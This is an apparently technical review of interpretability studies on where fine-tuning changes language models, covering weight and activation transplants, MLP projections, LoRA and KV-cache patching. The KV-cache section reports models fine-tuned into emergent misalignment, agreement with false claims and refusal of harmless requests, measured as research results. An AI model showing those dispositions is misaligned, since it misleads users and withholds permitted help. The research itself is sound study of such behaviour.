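E(c) ≈ average of [ Σ Δθ_p × ∂F/∂θ_p ] / (F_tuned − F_base)

The sum runs over the component's weights. Each term is the change in a weight during instruction tuning, multiplied by the slope of F with respect to that weight in the base model. The table compares the estimate with exact transplants, averaged over the six instructions.

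| Model | Top 20 heads in common | Top 1,000 neurons in common | Time for all neurons, exact | Time for all neurons, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66% | 80% | 25 hours | 6 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 53% | 5.6 days | 5 seconds |
| Llama 2 13B | 66% | 49% | 20 days | 28 seconds |

An overlap of 49 percent is far above chance, but about half of the 13B model's top neurons are different under the exact test. This matters because most of the researchers' findings about neurons rest on the estimate. They ran exact neuron transplants only in a limited number of cases, to measure the time saved.

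### Gate and up over down

A neuron's estimated score is the sum of a gate part, an up part and a down part, so the researchers could rank neurons by each part. Ranking by gate alone or by up alone recovered much of the full ranking, while ranking by down alone did much worse. They then chose neurons by each score, restored them in the base model and measured how much of the instruction-following returned. Choosing by the gate and up scores together restored the most, and up alone restored more than gate alone. The paper plots these results as averages over all six instructions and describes them only in words, so the order is clearer than the size of the gaps.

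This is some of the most direct support for the claim that gate and up matter more than down, because training could change all three matrices in these models. The three projections are the same size, so using more weights could explain only the combined score's advantage.

The second test seems to vary only how the researchers chose the neurons, not which of each chosen neuron's weights they restored. If so, it shows that changes to the gate and up weights best indicate which neurons matter. It doesn't show that a base model would follow instructions if it had new gate and up projections but kept its old down projections. Showing that would take a keep test on the matrices themselves.

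The estimate may also partly explain the lead of up over gate. If x stays fixed, a neuron's activation is exactly linear in its up output, so a slope predicts the effect of an up change well. When a gate change opens a closed neuron, the slope can have the wrong sign. If instruction tuning opened some neurons this way, they would rank too low on the gate score, and the combined score would also miss the cross term between gate and up. Repeating the comparison with exact transplants of a few thousand neurons would show how much this matters.

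Ranking the matrices by how much they changed gives a different order. In the 3B model, instruction tuning changed the MLPs more than attention on average, and the gate weights especially, but the up score was better for identifying useful neurons. Panigrahi and colleagues similarly found that, in RoBERTa, very small grafts of the weights that had changed most worked much worse than grafts of that size chosen with the learned mask.

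### Early neurons, middle heads and late neurons

The depth results are much less favourable to the hypothesis. For the capital-letters instruction, the neurons with the highest recovery scores were mostly in shallow layers. Disabling a fairly small set of them in the tuned model could make the behaviour collapse abruptly, and restoring them in the base model brought much of it back.

The attention heads that stood out in activation transplants were in the middle layers. Disabling a few of them badly damaged instruction-following, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it. In the tuned model, the important heads attended to the instruction's words much more than they did in the base model. The researchers conclude that shallow neurons first represent the instruction, middle heads gather that signal and pass it on, and later neurons turn it into text. Restoring the later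 neurons also recovered a large part of the behaviour.

If this is right, the MLP changes that matter most for these instructions are towards the two ends of the network, and the middle layers contribute mainly through attention. F can reflect changes in most middle neurons, because it is measured at layer 17 of 28 and most of the central half comes before that. Components after layer 17 can't affect F, so for those layers the researchers used KL divergence to measure how close the output probabilities came to the tuned model's. Some of the apparent division into stages could come from using different measures before and after layer 17, but in a check on the 8B model, both measures picked out largely the same heads and neurons.

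A more serious problem is that transplanting one component at a time favours early layers. A copied neuron in layer 2 receives almost the same input as it would in the tuned model, while one in layer 14 lacks any new signal from the tuned layers before it. Suppose that fine-tuning makes an early neuron produce a new signal and makes a middle neuron amplify it three times as much as before:

| Updates present | Early signal | Amplification in the middle | Result |
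|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Early only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Middle only | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Copying only the early update recovers a third of the effect, and copying only the middle update recovers none of it. Yet removing the middle update from the tuned model loses two thirds of the effect. The gradient estimate also understates the middle update's importance, because it is computed in the base model, where the early signal is zero. A low recovery score for a middle neuron is therefore weak evidence that its update is unimportant. The high scores of the early neurons are more reliable, since they show that early updates can start the process without later ones.

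### Why the two kinds of transplant disagree

The same reasoning explains why weight and activation transplants rank different components highest. Suppose a middle-layer head carries the signal "use capitals" from the instruction to the start of the answer. An activation transplant copies the head's output with the signal already in it, but after a weight transplant the head has no signal to pass on. The head therefore correctly scores high in the activation transplant and low in the weight transplant.

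To look for a direct link between the two rankings, the researchers took the 20 heads that ranked highest in activation transplants. For each head, they used gradients to find the 200 earlier neurons whose weight changes best supplied it, then compared these with the neurons they had found with weight transplants. The table gives the share of neurons in common.

| Model | Capital letters, average over 20 heads | All six instructions, average over 20 heads | All six instructions, best head |
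|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.54 |

These overlaps are far too large to be chance, but the two lists aren't fully independent evidence. Both depend on the same weight changes and on gradients of the same yardstick, so some agreement is expected.

The table also shows a problem with using the capital-letters instruction for most of the detailed results. That instruction had the highest 20-head average of the six in all three models, while the average for avoiding commas was only 0.25 in the 3B model. The researchers repeated some of the disabling and restoring experiments with the title instruction and found the same pattern at all three sizes. They also tested Gemma 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models, but only on capital letters and without separating early from late layers.

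The important neurons differ between instructions too. Restoring the top 2,000 early neurons for one instruction usually helped with that instruction more than with the others. So the shallow layers don't seem to contain one set of neurons for following instructions in general.

### How much the selected components can do

As a broader test, the researchers restored only the top 5 percent of heads and neurons in each base model. This recovered a substantial part of the tuned model's performance, and components chosen by weight transplants did better than those chosen by activation transplants. In the 3B model, 5 percent is about 11,500 neurons with 106 million weights, a much coarser selection than Panigrahi and colleagues' 8,500 individual weights.

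They also used the scores to merge fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 13B, weighting each neuron and head towards the version with the higher score for it. A merger of the code and instruction models averaged 37.8 percent over six benchmarks, compared with 34.5 percent for the best earlier merging method. Most of the gain was on IFEval, where the merged model scored 54.0 percent and a plain average of the two models' weights scored 40.3 percent. But the instruction model itself scored only 35.5 percent on IFEval, so the merger must have done more than preserve the right neurons. The scores are useful for merging, but it is hard to infer from this result that they locate the behaviour correctly.

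### Exchanging weights token by token

All of these transplants use the same mixture of weights for a whole prompt. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) varied the mixture from token to token to find where a model retrieves a fact it learned in fine-tuning. They trained four small models on about 10,000 short texts generated from 1,000 records of invented films, then gave them prompts such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". They counted an answer as correct if the co-star's name was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

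One set of experiments used all the fine-tuned weights on some tokens and all the original weights on the others. Later tokens could still attend to the keys and values that the fine-tuned weights had produced earlier in the prompt.

| Tokens that the fine-tuned weights process | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First actor's name and last token | Nearly as high as the fully fine-tuned model's |
| First actor's name only, or last token only | Varies by model and wording; sometimes enough |
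| All tokens except these | Close to zero |

The model can therefore retrieve the fact by two routes: while it reads the actor's name, adding the fact to the residual stream, or at the last token, just before answering. Where either route is enough alone, the two are redundant, like the toy network with its threshold at 1. The last-token route was much stronger in Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 1.1 2B than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B. Only the first two have gated MLPs, but the models differ in many other ways, so gating may not be the reason.

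To find the matrices behind the last-token route, Nief and colleagues used a known weakness of language models. A model trained only on sentences that name Tom Cruise before Josh Hartnett can't reliably complete sentences that name them in the opposite order. They fine-tuned one model, the task model, on each pair of actors in a single order, and another, the relation model, on both orders. The task model learned the form of the question but couldn't answer it in the order being tested.

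Nief and colleagues then copied parts of the relation model into the task model at the last token only. In Llama and Gemma, copying the attention output projections and the MLPs recovered almost as much as copying all the attention and MLP weights, including the query, key and value projections. Copying the output projections and MLPs in only the last quarter of the layers produced most of the effect. Copying the MLPs without the output projections worked noticeably less well, which surprised Nief and colleagues.

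This supports the idea that MLPs help retrieve new facts, but in late layers and together with attention. It also fits Shao and Wu's evidence that the output projection can carry much of what a model learns in fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues didn't separate the gate, up and down projections. They also didn't test which layers matter while the model reads the actor's name, so the middle layers could still be important for that route.

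When Nief and colleagues started from the original model instead, the last-token route needed attention weights from the task model, both at the actor's name and at the last token. This may explain why earlier experiments that disabled whole blocks found attention more important than MLPs for recalling facts. Disabling attention removes the model's general ability to bring information to the last token, while exchanging its weights removes only what fine-tuning changed.

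The redundancy may partly result from heavy training on a few sentence templates. Each route alone became weaker in Gemma when the learning rate was lower and ordinary text was mixed into the training data. The same happened when Gemma learned from 20 Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, along with rephrased versions of each. In both cases, the actor's name and the last token together remained the important positions.

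## Transplanting activations from fine-tuned models

Activation transplants show where new behaviour passes through the network, which may be far from the weights that fine-tuning changed. Transplanting MLP activations transfers the behaviour well, but this can happen even when fine-tuning did not change the MLP weights.

### Two models and one input

An activation transplant copies activations from one model into another while both run on the same input, as *Weight Patching* describes. Ordinary activation patching, as in the "Nobel Peace" example, uses one model and two inputs. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash and colleagues used transplants to study entity tracking, which means following what a text says about several things, such as which box holds which object. They copied the outputs of attention heads from fine-tuned models into the base model. The base model already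 had a circuit for the task, and they traced the gain from fine-tuning to an improved step in that circuit.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), copying just 16 directions of the fine-tuned model's activations at layer 18 into the base model brought it to between 91 and 94 percent of the fine-tuned model's performance. The base model already scored 36.3 percent, so the copied directions recovered a somewhat smaller share of the gain from fine-tuning. *Representational Inertia* (2026) reports that the opposite transplant, inserting the base model's activations at one layer of a fine-tuned model, reverses its fine-tuned behaviour. Where that happens, the changed weights after that layer can't be enough on their own to produce the behaviour.

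### A few components out of 408

In *Specialist Mediators*, Asiaee (2026) used cross-model transplants to find the components that carry the effect of full fine-tuning. The main experiments used Pythia-410M, a small model with 24 layers and 16 attention heads per layer. Asiaee fine-tuned separate copies on GSM8K's word problems, on MMLU, and on PubMedQA's yes/no/maybe questions about biomedical research. Each copy was trained on 1,024 examples. The 408 candidates for copying were the model's 384 attention heads and 24 MLP blocks.

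The score ψ was the average log-probability of the tokens in the reference answer, including the end-of-sequence token that makes the model stop. The recovery of a set of components is

(ψ_patched − ψ_base) / (ψ_specialist − ψ_base)

On MMLU, fine-tuning raised the score by 3.82, so a transplant that raised it by 1.91 would recover 50 percent of that gain. Asiaee copied the components one at a time to rank them, then copied the highest-ranked ones together and tested them on new questions. The table gives averages over three training runs.

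| Task | MLP blocks in the top five | Top 3 recover | Top 5 recover | Top 16 recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4.7 | 30% | 42% | 82% |
| MMLU | 3.3 | 88% | 97% | 99% |
| PubMedQA | 5.0 | 87% | 98% | 103% |

Recovery can exceed 100 percent because the mixed model sometimes scores slightly better than the specialist. Asiaee tested the larger Pythia-1.4B only on PubMedQA and with one training run. In that model, the top five were again all MLP blocks and recovered 88 percent.

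Asiaee's main results rely on a faster ranking that scores components in groups. The top five components in this ranking recovered 34, 93 and 103 percent on the three tasks, but on GSM8K an average of only 1.3 of the five were MLP blocks. The ranking put all 24 MLP blocks of the 410M model in one group and held the other blocks in the group at their base activations while scoring each one, so a block's score left out any effect it had through later MLP blocks. On GSM8K, much of the MLP blocks' effect apparently runs through other MLP blocks.

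The ranking also favours MLP blocks because of their size. In Pythia-410M, one MLP block has 32 times as many weights as one attention head. When Asiaee copied every component of one type, attention did better on two of the three tasks:

| Components copied | GSM8K | MMLU | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 384 attention heads | 74% | 94% | 103% |
| All 24 MLP blocks | −161% | 75% | 104% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 101% |

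Copying all the MLP outputs made the GSM8K score much worse than the base model's, probably because the copied outputs were incompatible with those of the base model's attention heads. The strong result for attention may be partly due to changes in earlier MLPs.

The size of an activation change poorly predicted its importance. In Pythia-1.4B, copying the three components whose activations had changed most moved the score in the wrong direction by an amount equal to 80 percent of the gain from fine-tuning.

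Asiaee plots the positions of the 40 highest-ranked components but does not discuss their depth, and so draws no conclusion about middle layers. The study provides no evidence about gate projections because Pythia has none. In any model, copying an MLP block's whole output would not separate the effects of its input projections from those of its output projection.

### Learning when to stop

The specialists had learned little about their subjects. Accuracy rose from 2.0 to 3.5 percent on GSM8K and from 22.7 to 23.9 percent on MMLU, still below the 25 percent expected from guessing. PubMedQA accuracy rose from 40.4 to 54.1 percent, but that specialist answered "yes" to 99.7 percent of the questions and did no better than a model that always gave the most common answer.

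Much of what the fine-tuned models learned was to stop after the answer. The end-of-sequence token accounted for 89 percent of the score gain on MMLU, about 62 percent on PubMedQA and 6 percent on GSM8K. MMLU and PubMedQA are also the two tasks where five components recovered nearly all of the gain. On GSM8K, where the reference answers average 98 tokens, the effect was much more spread out. Asiaee's results are good evidence that a few MLP blocks can carry a simple change of format, but much weaker evidence that they can carry new knowledge or skill.

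### Why good localization didn't give better adapters

If a few components carry the new behaviour, adapters near them might learn it more efficiently. Asiaee tested this by training adapters on 6, 12 or 18 of the 24 layers, at ranks 4, 8 and 16. Adapters on all 24 layers had lower ranks, so every method had the same number of trainable parameters. The table gives the average loss on test answers (lower is better).

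| Layers adapted | GSM8K | MMLU | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with the highest-ranked attention heads | 1.310 | 0.727 | 1.178 |
| Random | 1.278 | 0.730 | 1.192 |
| Those whose weights changed most in full fine-tuning | 1.278 | 0.739 | 1.226 |
| All 24 | 1.227 | 0.727 | 1.296 |

On GSM8K, adapting the layers selected by the transplants worked worse than adapting random layers. On the other two tasks, the selected layers gave the lowest average loss, but by less than the variation between training runs. Adapting only one to three selected layers also gave no reliable advantage over adapting random ones. The test may understate any benefit of localization, because Asiaee chose layers by their attention heads even though MLP blocks ranked highest.

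Asiaee also proves a bound that separates the two problems. Let δ be the average distance between the outputs of the patched model and the specialist, and let ε be the average distance between the outputs of some adapter and the patched model. Then

loss(adapter) ≤ loss(specialist) + L (δ + ε)

where L limits how fast the loss can change with the outputs. For the usual cross-entropy loss, with distances between logits (the scores a model turns into probabilities), L is √2. If both gaps are 0.05, the adapter's loss is at most 0.14 above the specialist's. If δ stays at 0.05 but ε is 2, the bound allows an excess of 2.9.

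Good localization makes δ small but doesn't affect ε. A transplant inserts a finished activation, but an adapter in the same place has to compute it from the base model's inputs with limited rank. Asiaee measured neither gap, so the bound shows how good localization and poor adapters can occur together, but it doesn't prove that a large ε was the cause here. A trained adapter can also perform poorly because it had too little data or the optimiser didn't find the best solution.

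### MLPs that carry a change made in attention

Activation transplants can make a component appear responsible for an effect of fine-tuning even when fine-tuning did not change that component. Suppose fine-tuning teaches an attention block to write a signal of 1, and an unchanged MLP in a later layer multiplies the signal by 3 to produce the answer. In the base model, the signal and the answer are both 0. Copying the attention block's output into the base model raises the answer to 3, the full effect. Copying the MLP's output also gives 3, and so does copying both, so adding the separate scores would count the same effect twice. Transplanting the MLP's *weights* leaves the answer at 0, because they are the same in both models.

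In *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026) trained rank-8 adapters on only the query, key and value projections of the 24-layer Qwen2.5-0.5B, using four datasets of instructions, code and dialogue. They then intervened on one attention or MLP block at a time and measured how much the probability of the model's top prediction changed. MLP blocks accounted for 58.4 percent of the total effect, even though the adapters changed no MLP weights.

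That figure may mostly describe the base model. On three of the datasets, the MLP share was already 56 to 60 percent in a reference measurement without adapters. To isolate the adapters' effect better, Zuo and his co-authors recorded each block's output with the adapters switched off, then put one recorded output at a time into the adapted model. Each replacement removed only what the adapters had changed in that block's output. The MLP share in this second experiment was 62 to 64 percent. Most of the measured effect therefore passed through MLPs even though all of it began in attention, so a researcher who didn't know where the adapters were could easily have looked for them in the MLPs instead.

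The results by depth don't show that the middle layers matter most. The first three layers were among the seven most important for all four datasets, while the other four layers in the top seven varied by dataset. In two larger models, MLPs accounted for about 65 percent of the effect in the first fifth of the layers, 55 percent in the next two fifths and 60 percent in the last two fifths. Any such test favours early layers, because a disturbance there passes through the rest of the network.

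Zuo and colleagues had more success than Asiaee in using importance scores to place adapters. They set each block's output to zero in the base model, summed the effects for each layer, and adapted the 8 highest-scoring of the 28 layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B. At rank 16, this averaged 59.1 percent on commonsense questions, compared with 56.9 percent for adapters in every layer. The advantage disappeared in models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. In a separate test on a 36-layer model, adapting 12 selected layers gave a perplexity of 12.3, which was better than 12 random layers (16.4) but worse than all 36 (5.75). The scores measure how much the base model depends on each layer, so they can help with placement without showing which layers fine-tuned behaviour passes through.

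### A small adapter that starts a longer computation

In the next example, frozen middle layers perform most of the computation. Jin, Deng and Wang (2026), in *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, gave models short programs such as K = apple, B = K, D = B and asked for the value of D. The main tests mixed two such chains in one program. With chains of 24 lines, the 36-layer Qwen3-8B answered correctly 15.5 percent of the time.

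Jin and colleagues then froze the model and trained a single rank-8 adapter. It changes the residual stream directly, where the stream enters layer 14 (counting from 0):

h ← s h + B A h

The number s ended up very close to 1. The adapter has 65,537 parameters. It acts on each token separately, so only the frozen attention layers can move information between lines. Accuracy on 24-line chains rose to 99 percent.

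The researchers followed the computation by training linear probes to identify each line's chain from its activations. In the unmodified model, the probes could do this for the first four lines by layer 17, and for no more lines in later layers. With the adapter, they could do it for five lines after layer 16, nine after layer 20 and all sixteen lines of the test programs after layer 22. Over the same layers, attention heads attended to positions progressively further back along their own chain.

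Attention cuts show that these layers are necessary. Jin and colleagues blocked each line's attention to the line that defines its variable. Blocking it in layers 14 to 22 reduced accuracy on chains of 6 to 12 lines to about 50 percent, which is chance when there are two chains. Blocking it in layers 23 to 29 left accuracy at 98 percent or higher. An activation transplant from the adapted model would therefore probably point to layers 16 to 22, where training changed no weights.

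The separation is even cleaner in Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs its 24 layers several times. Jin and colleagues used an adapter only in the first pass. The later, unmodified passes then followed chains of about 25 lines, compared with at most 2.5 for the model without an adapter.

The main requirement for the adapter's position was that it come early enough. In Qwen3-8B, adapters at layers 6 to 19 all worked well, but moving the adapter from layer 20 to layer 21 cut the longest chain the model followed reliably from 20.5 lines to 5.2. The pattern was similar on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Ordinary LoRA adapters in the early layers alone raised Qwen3-8B's score by 11.0 points, compared with 12.8 points for adapters in all layers and 0.4 for late layers. Training can therefore succeed even when the adapted layers come well before the ones that carry out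 the new computation.

These results support the idea that middle layers are important, but the causal evidence is about attention. Jin and colleagues removed attention heads and blocked attention between lines, but did not run a comparable test on MLPs.

### Reading the prompt or writing the answer

Activation transplants can also show when a behaviour arises. A transformer stores the keys and values of every token it has processed in its key-value (KV) cache, and later tokens attend to these instead of recomputing them. In a standard transformer, earlier tokens affect later ones only through this cache. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) exchanged caches between a base model and its fine-tuned version to find out whether new behaviour arises while the model reads the prompt or while it writes the answer.

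They trained rank-32 adapters on all linear layers of three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for 12 tasks of three types. They then copied the cache in both directions, either for the prompt alone or for both the prompt and the answer.

| Type of behaviour | Examples | Base model with the fine-tuned cache | Fine-tuned model with the base cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventions | Answering in German, refusing harmless requests | Mostly shows it | Mostly loses it |
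| Dispositions | Emergent misalignment, agreeing with false claims | Often shows it, sometimes less strongly | Mostly loses it |
| Capabilities | Extracting data as JSON, transcribing pronunciation | Mostly doesn't show it | Mostly keeps it |

Training Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice, using the recipe that produced the emergent-misalignment adapters, made 7.2 percent of its answers misaligned. The base model gave no misaligned answers with its own cache, but 4.8 percent of its answers were misaligned when it used the fine-tuned model's cache for both the prompt and the answer.

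Loos and Eberle suggest that, for conventions and dispositions, the adapters act like learned steering by writing something into the prompt's representations that activates a behaviour the base model can already produce. When Loos and Eberle copied the cache token by token, the base model's predictions shifted mostly at a few tokens in the system prompt and the chat template (the fixed markers around each message), especially the last token before the answer. These tokens appear in every training example, which makes them a convenient place to store a behaviour that should always apply.

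A cache may still be able to hold capabilities, even though they failed to transfer. Loos and Eberle cite work in which caches trained for this purpose matched fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. Their own result applies only to what ordinary fine-tuning stores in the cache.

The effect of swapping caches also depends on the training recipe. At the standard learning rate, the German-speaking version of Qwen2.5-7B stopped answering in German when it used the base model's cache for the prompt. After training at ten times that rate, it still answered in German 64 percent of the time. The fine-tuned cache made the base model answer in German 78 to 97 percent of the time at every learning rate tested with LoRA. At high rates, therefore, either the fine-tuned cache or the fine-tuned weights alone are usually enough to produce German. Full fine-tuning behaved like LoRA at a learning rate about eight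 times higher. At the highest rates of full fine-tuning, the cache lost much of its effect on the base model, so the split between prompt and answer may be quite different in models trained that way.

Exchanging caches doesn't separate the effects of MLP changes from those of attention changes. The keys and values in layer 12 depend on what earlier MLPs add to the residual stream, so a changed MLP can act through the cache even if the key and value projections didn't change. But the results do help determine which tokens to record MLP neurons on. If an MLP update makes a model answer in German by changing how it processes the prompt, the neurons responsible may fire mainly on the chat template, and recordings made only while the model generates its answer would miss them.

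## Why interpretability research looks at MLPs in the middle layers

Interpretability researchers were studying middle-layer MLPs, for two reasons, before anyone had tested which parts of a fine-tuning update matter. MLP neurons are easy to list and compare, and experiments on pretrained models had suggested that MLPs around the middle of the network store facts. Neither reason concerns fine-tuning directly, and the evidence that these MLPs store facts turned out to be weaker than it first looked.

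### Neurons as natural units

The residual stream has no preferred axes. Rotating every token's vector, and every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream to match, doesn't change what the model computes, apart from some details of normalisation. A single coordinate of the stream therefore needn't mean anything. The same is true of the numbers that pass between an attention head's value and output projections, because W_O W_V = (W_O M⁻¹)(M W_V) for any invertible matrix M.

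Changing the axes used to describe MLP neurons generally changes what the MLP computes. Suppose two neurons have gate outputs (2, −2) and up outputs (1, 1), so that their activations are 1.76 and −0.24. If we change the axes by replacing each pair (p, q) with (p + q, p − q)/√2, the gate outputs become (0, 2.83), the up outputs become (1.41, 0), and both activations are exactly zero. No later matrix can recover the original activations from zeros. The entry-by-entry product would cause this even without SiLU, since the products would be 2 and −2 before the change and zero after it. In general, only trivial changes leave the MLP's output the same, such as reordering the neurons or doubling a neuron's up weights and halving its down column.

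Two researchers who study the same model will start from the same list of neurons, and they can read a gate or up update as a list of changes to individual neurons. But a neuron may not have a single clear meaning. In the model that Ward and colleagues adapted for reasoning, only about a fifth of the MLP neurons they examined did. The shared list of neurons makes MLPs easy to study, but it exists in every layer and applies equally to all three MLP matrices, so it gives no reason to expect the important changes in the middle layers or in the gate and up projections.

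### Tracing a fact through GPT-2 XL

The best-known reason to look at the middle comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), by Meng, Bau and colleagues. They studied how the 48-layer GPT-2 XL completes about 1,000 factual statements, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the answer is Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, uses three runs:

1. Run the model on the normal prompt and save its activations.
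2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", which makes the correct answer less likely.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved activation at one token and one layer.

If "Seattle" has a probability of 0.30 in the first run, 0.02 in the second and 0.20 in the third, restoring that activation has an effect of 0.18.

On average, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject recovered as much as 8.7 points, peaking at layer 15. Meng and colleagues then restored only MLP outputs or only attention outputs, in windows of about ten layers. At the same token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. They concluded that middle-layer MLPs retrieve facts about the subject as the model processes the end of its name,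 which fits the view of MLPs as key-value memories.

Layer 15 is about a third of the way through the network, so it only just falls within the central half. A ten-layer window also gives little information about exact depth. The size of the peak depends on the method. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Nanda found a much weaker MLP peak when they replaced the subject with another real subject instead of adding noise.

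Meng and colleagues used their tracing result to design ROME, which rewrites a fact by making a rank-one change to one MLP's output matrix. That matrix corresponds to the down projection, so even if the tracing result is right, ROME does not support focusing on the gate and up projections.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing predicts the best layer to edit. For many facts, they measured the tracing effect at several layers of GPT-J, edited the fact at each one, and scored the edits. The choice of layer alone explained about 95 percent of the variation in ROME's success, because some layers are easier to edit than others, whatever the fact. The tracing results explained almost none of the rest. They also tried versions of the task closer to tracing, such as making the model give the original answer despite a noisy subject. In those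 versions, tracing explained only about 3 percentage points of the variation beyond what the choice of layer explained.

A tracing peak alone doesn't justify editing or adapting a layer. Tracing may still be right about where a fact passes through the network, because an edit only has to add a strong enough new signal before later layers use it, and many layers can do that. The problem extends to fine-tuning. In Asiaee's experiments with adapters, layers chosen by activation transplants did no better than random ones on word problems.

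*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways to choose which components to train when removing or replacing facts. Changes made by training components identified with the lookup step carried over better to other question formats, and were harder to undo by retraining, than changes made by training components chosen mainly for their effect on the output. Locating components can therefore help with editing, but this seems to require knowing what a component does as well as how much the answer depends on it.

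### Groups of neurons in adapted MLPs

Studies of adapted MLPs have often described when features are active, as with the reasoning adapter, but have less often shown what those features cause. In *Hedonic Neurons*, Chowdhury and colleagues looked for groups of neurons that act together, on the theory that single neurons are too small a unit of analysis.

Their rank-8 adapters covered only the MLPs of layers 7 to 14, so they assumed the claim about depth without testing it. They chose these layers partly because linear probes on activations predicted standard ranking statistics increasingly well from the lower to the middle layers. But several of those statistics kept getting easier to predict up to the last layer, so this trend doesn't justify stopping at layer 14.

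The method comes from game theory. In a hedonic game, players form groups, and each player cares only about who else is in its own group. Here the players are the neurons of one layer. Chowdhury and colleagues used two formulas for how much neuron i values neuron j as a partner. The first is

(1 − |cos(v_i, v_j)|) × correlation(a_i, a_j)

which is high when two neurons fire together but write in different directions. With a correlation of 0.8 and a cosine of 0.1, the value is 0.72. The second is based on removal:

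−average of [ℓ₋ᵢⱼ − ℓ₋ᵢ − ℓ₋ⱼ + ℓ]

Here ℓ is the model's relevance score, and a subscript names the neurons that have gone back to their weights from before fine-tuning.

An algorithm then samples 800,000 candidate groups of two to ten neurons. For each neuron, it takes the best sampled group containing that neuron and selects the three top-ranked partners from it. The algorithm looks for a set of neurons whose selected partners are all in the set, records the set as a group, removes it and repeats. A typical layer had about 500 groups of two or more neurons, including about 100 pairs and one group of more than 150 neurons.

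Chowdhury and colleagues tested the groups by restoring them to their original weights one at a time. The table gives the resulting drop in NDCG on the ranking task.

| How the groups were formed | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, with the same sizes | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| K-means clustering of activations | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Hierarchical clustering | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
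| Hedonic game, co-activation formula | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Hedonic game, removal formula | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The random groups serve as a control, showing that group size doesn't explain the larger drops. Groups from the removal formula also tracked known ranking statistics much more closely than hierarchical clusters did. The best-matching statistic explained 63 to 67 percent of the variance in a group's average activation, compared with 16 to 18 percent for the clusters.

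The drops are surprisingly large, though. Fine-tuning raised NDCG from about 0.18 to 0.75, so a drop of 0.14 is a quarter of the gain. The eight layers have about 4,000 groups in total, 500 in each, and if the typical drop were 0.14, the separate drops would add up to nearly 1,000 times the gain. The figures probably describe the most important groups, but Chowdhury and colleagues don't explain how they chose the groups they reported.

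A more basic problem is that the bracket in the removal formula, as described, is zero for every pair of neurons in the same layer. Chowdhury and colleagues calculate ℓ immediately after the layer's MLP, as a weighted sum of the residual stream's entries plus a constant. Each neuron adds its own vector to the stream, so its contribution to ℓ doesn't depend on the other neurons in that layer. If the score is 10 and two neurons contribute 1 and 2, the bracket is 7 − 9 − 8 + 10 = 0. The published interactions are not zero, so the code must differ from the description. The code may, for example, include the model's final normalisation, in which case some of the apparent cooperation could come from neurons changing the overall scale.

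The formula's sign is also confusing. When the toy network's threshold is 1, either neuron can replace the other, and the formula gives +1, which Chowdhury and colleagues call synergy. When the threshold is 2, the behaviour needs both neurons, and the formula gives −1, which they call redundancy. The co-activation formula has neither problem, so its result is more trustworthy. Removing its groups still did at least twice as much damage as removing the clusters.

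The models were also trained to predict two simple statistics, one of which was the share of the query's words that appear in the document. That share lies between 0 and 1, so always answering 0.5 would give a mean squared error of at most 0.25. After fine-tuning, the error was 0.05 for Pythia, 0.52 for Llama and 10.94 for Mistral. Only Pythia learned the task, and it has no gate projections. Groups found in the other two models can hardly explain how a model computes this statistic.

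In an analysis they call exploratory, Chowdhury and colleagues tried to follow groups from layer to layer, and report that 51 to 76 percent of the ranking groups disappear at the next layer. Their formula takes the link from neuron p to the next layer from column p of that layer's gate and up matrices. But those columns correspond to the 4,096 coordinates of Llama's residual stream, not to the previous layer's 14,336 neurons. To connect the two layers, the formula would have to include the down projection between them. Without it, the percentages don't measure how many groups disappear.

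### The layers that change and the layers that matter

A natural way to find where fine-tuning acted is to look for the largest changes. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) compared the size of changes with a causal estimate of importance. They fully fine-tuned four models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, on two datasets each for sentiment classification, question answering and translation.

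To estimate importance, they corrupted each input by masking the words that mattered, such as "tedious" in a film review. They then scored every connection between components, where Δa is the change that the corruption sends along the connection and ∇L is the gradient of the model's preference for the correct answer:

score = |average of ∇L · Δa|

The 400 highest-scoring connections were enough to keep at least 90 percent of performance in the tested settings. Corrupting them lowered performance by 79 to 86 percent. Corrupting 400 random connections lowered it by 44 to 67 percent, so the scores identify connections that matter more than most, but many others matter too.

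Li and colleagues found that importance was concentrated in a few layers. They measured this with an entropy that is 1 when all layers are equally important and 0 when one layer has all the importance, and the values ranged from 0.40 to 0.74. In a 16-layer model, four equally important layers would give a value of 0.5. However, the internal representations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the network, and the layers whose attention patterns changed most were often not the important ones. Li and colleagues call the relationship weak but report no correlation coefficient.

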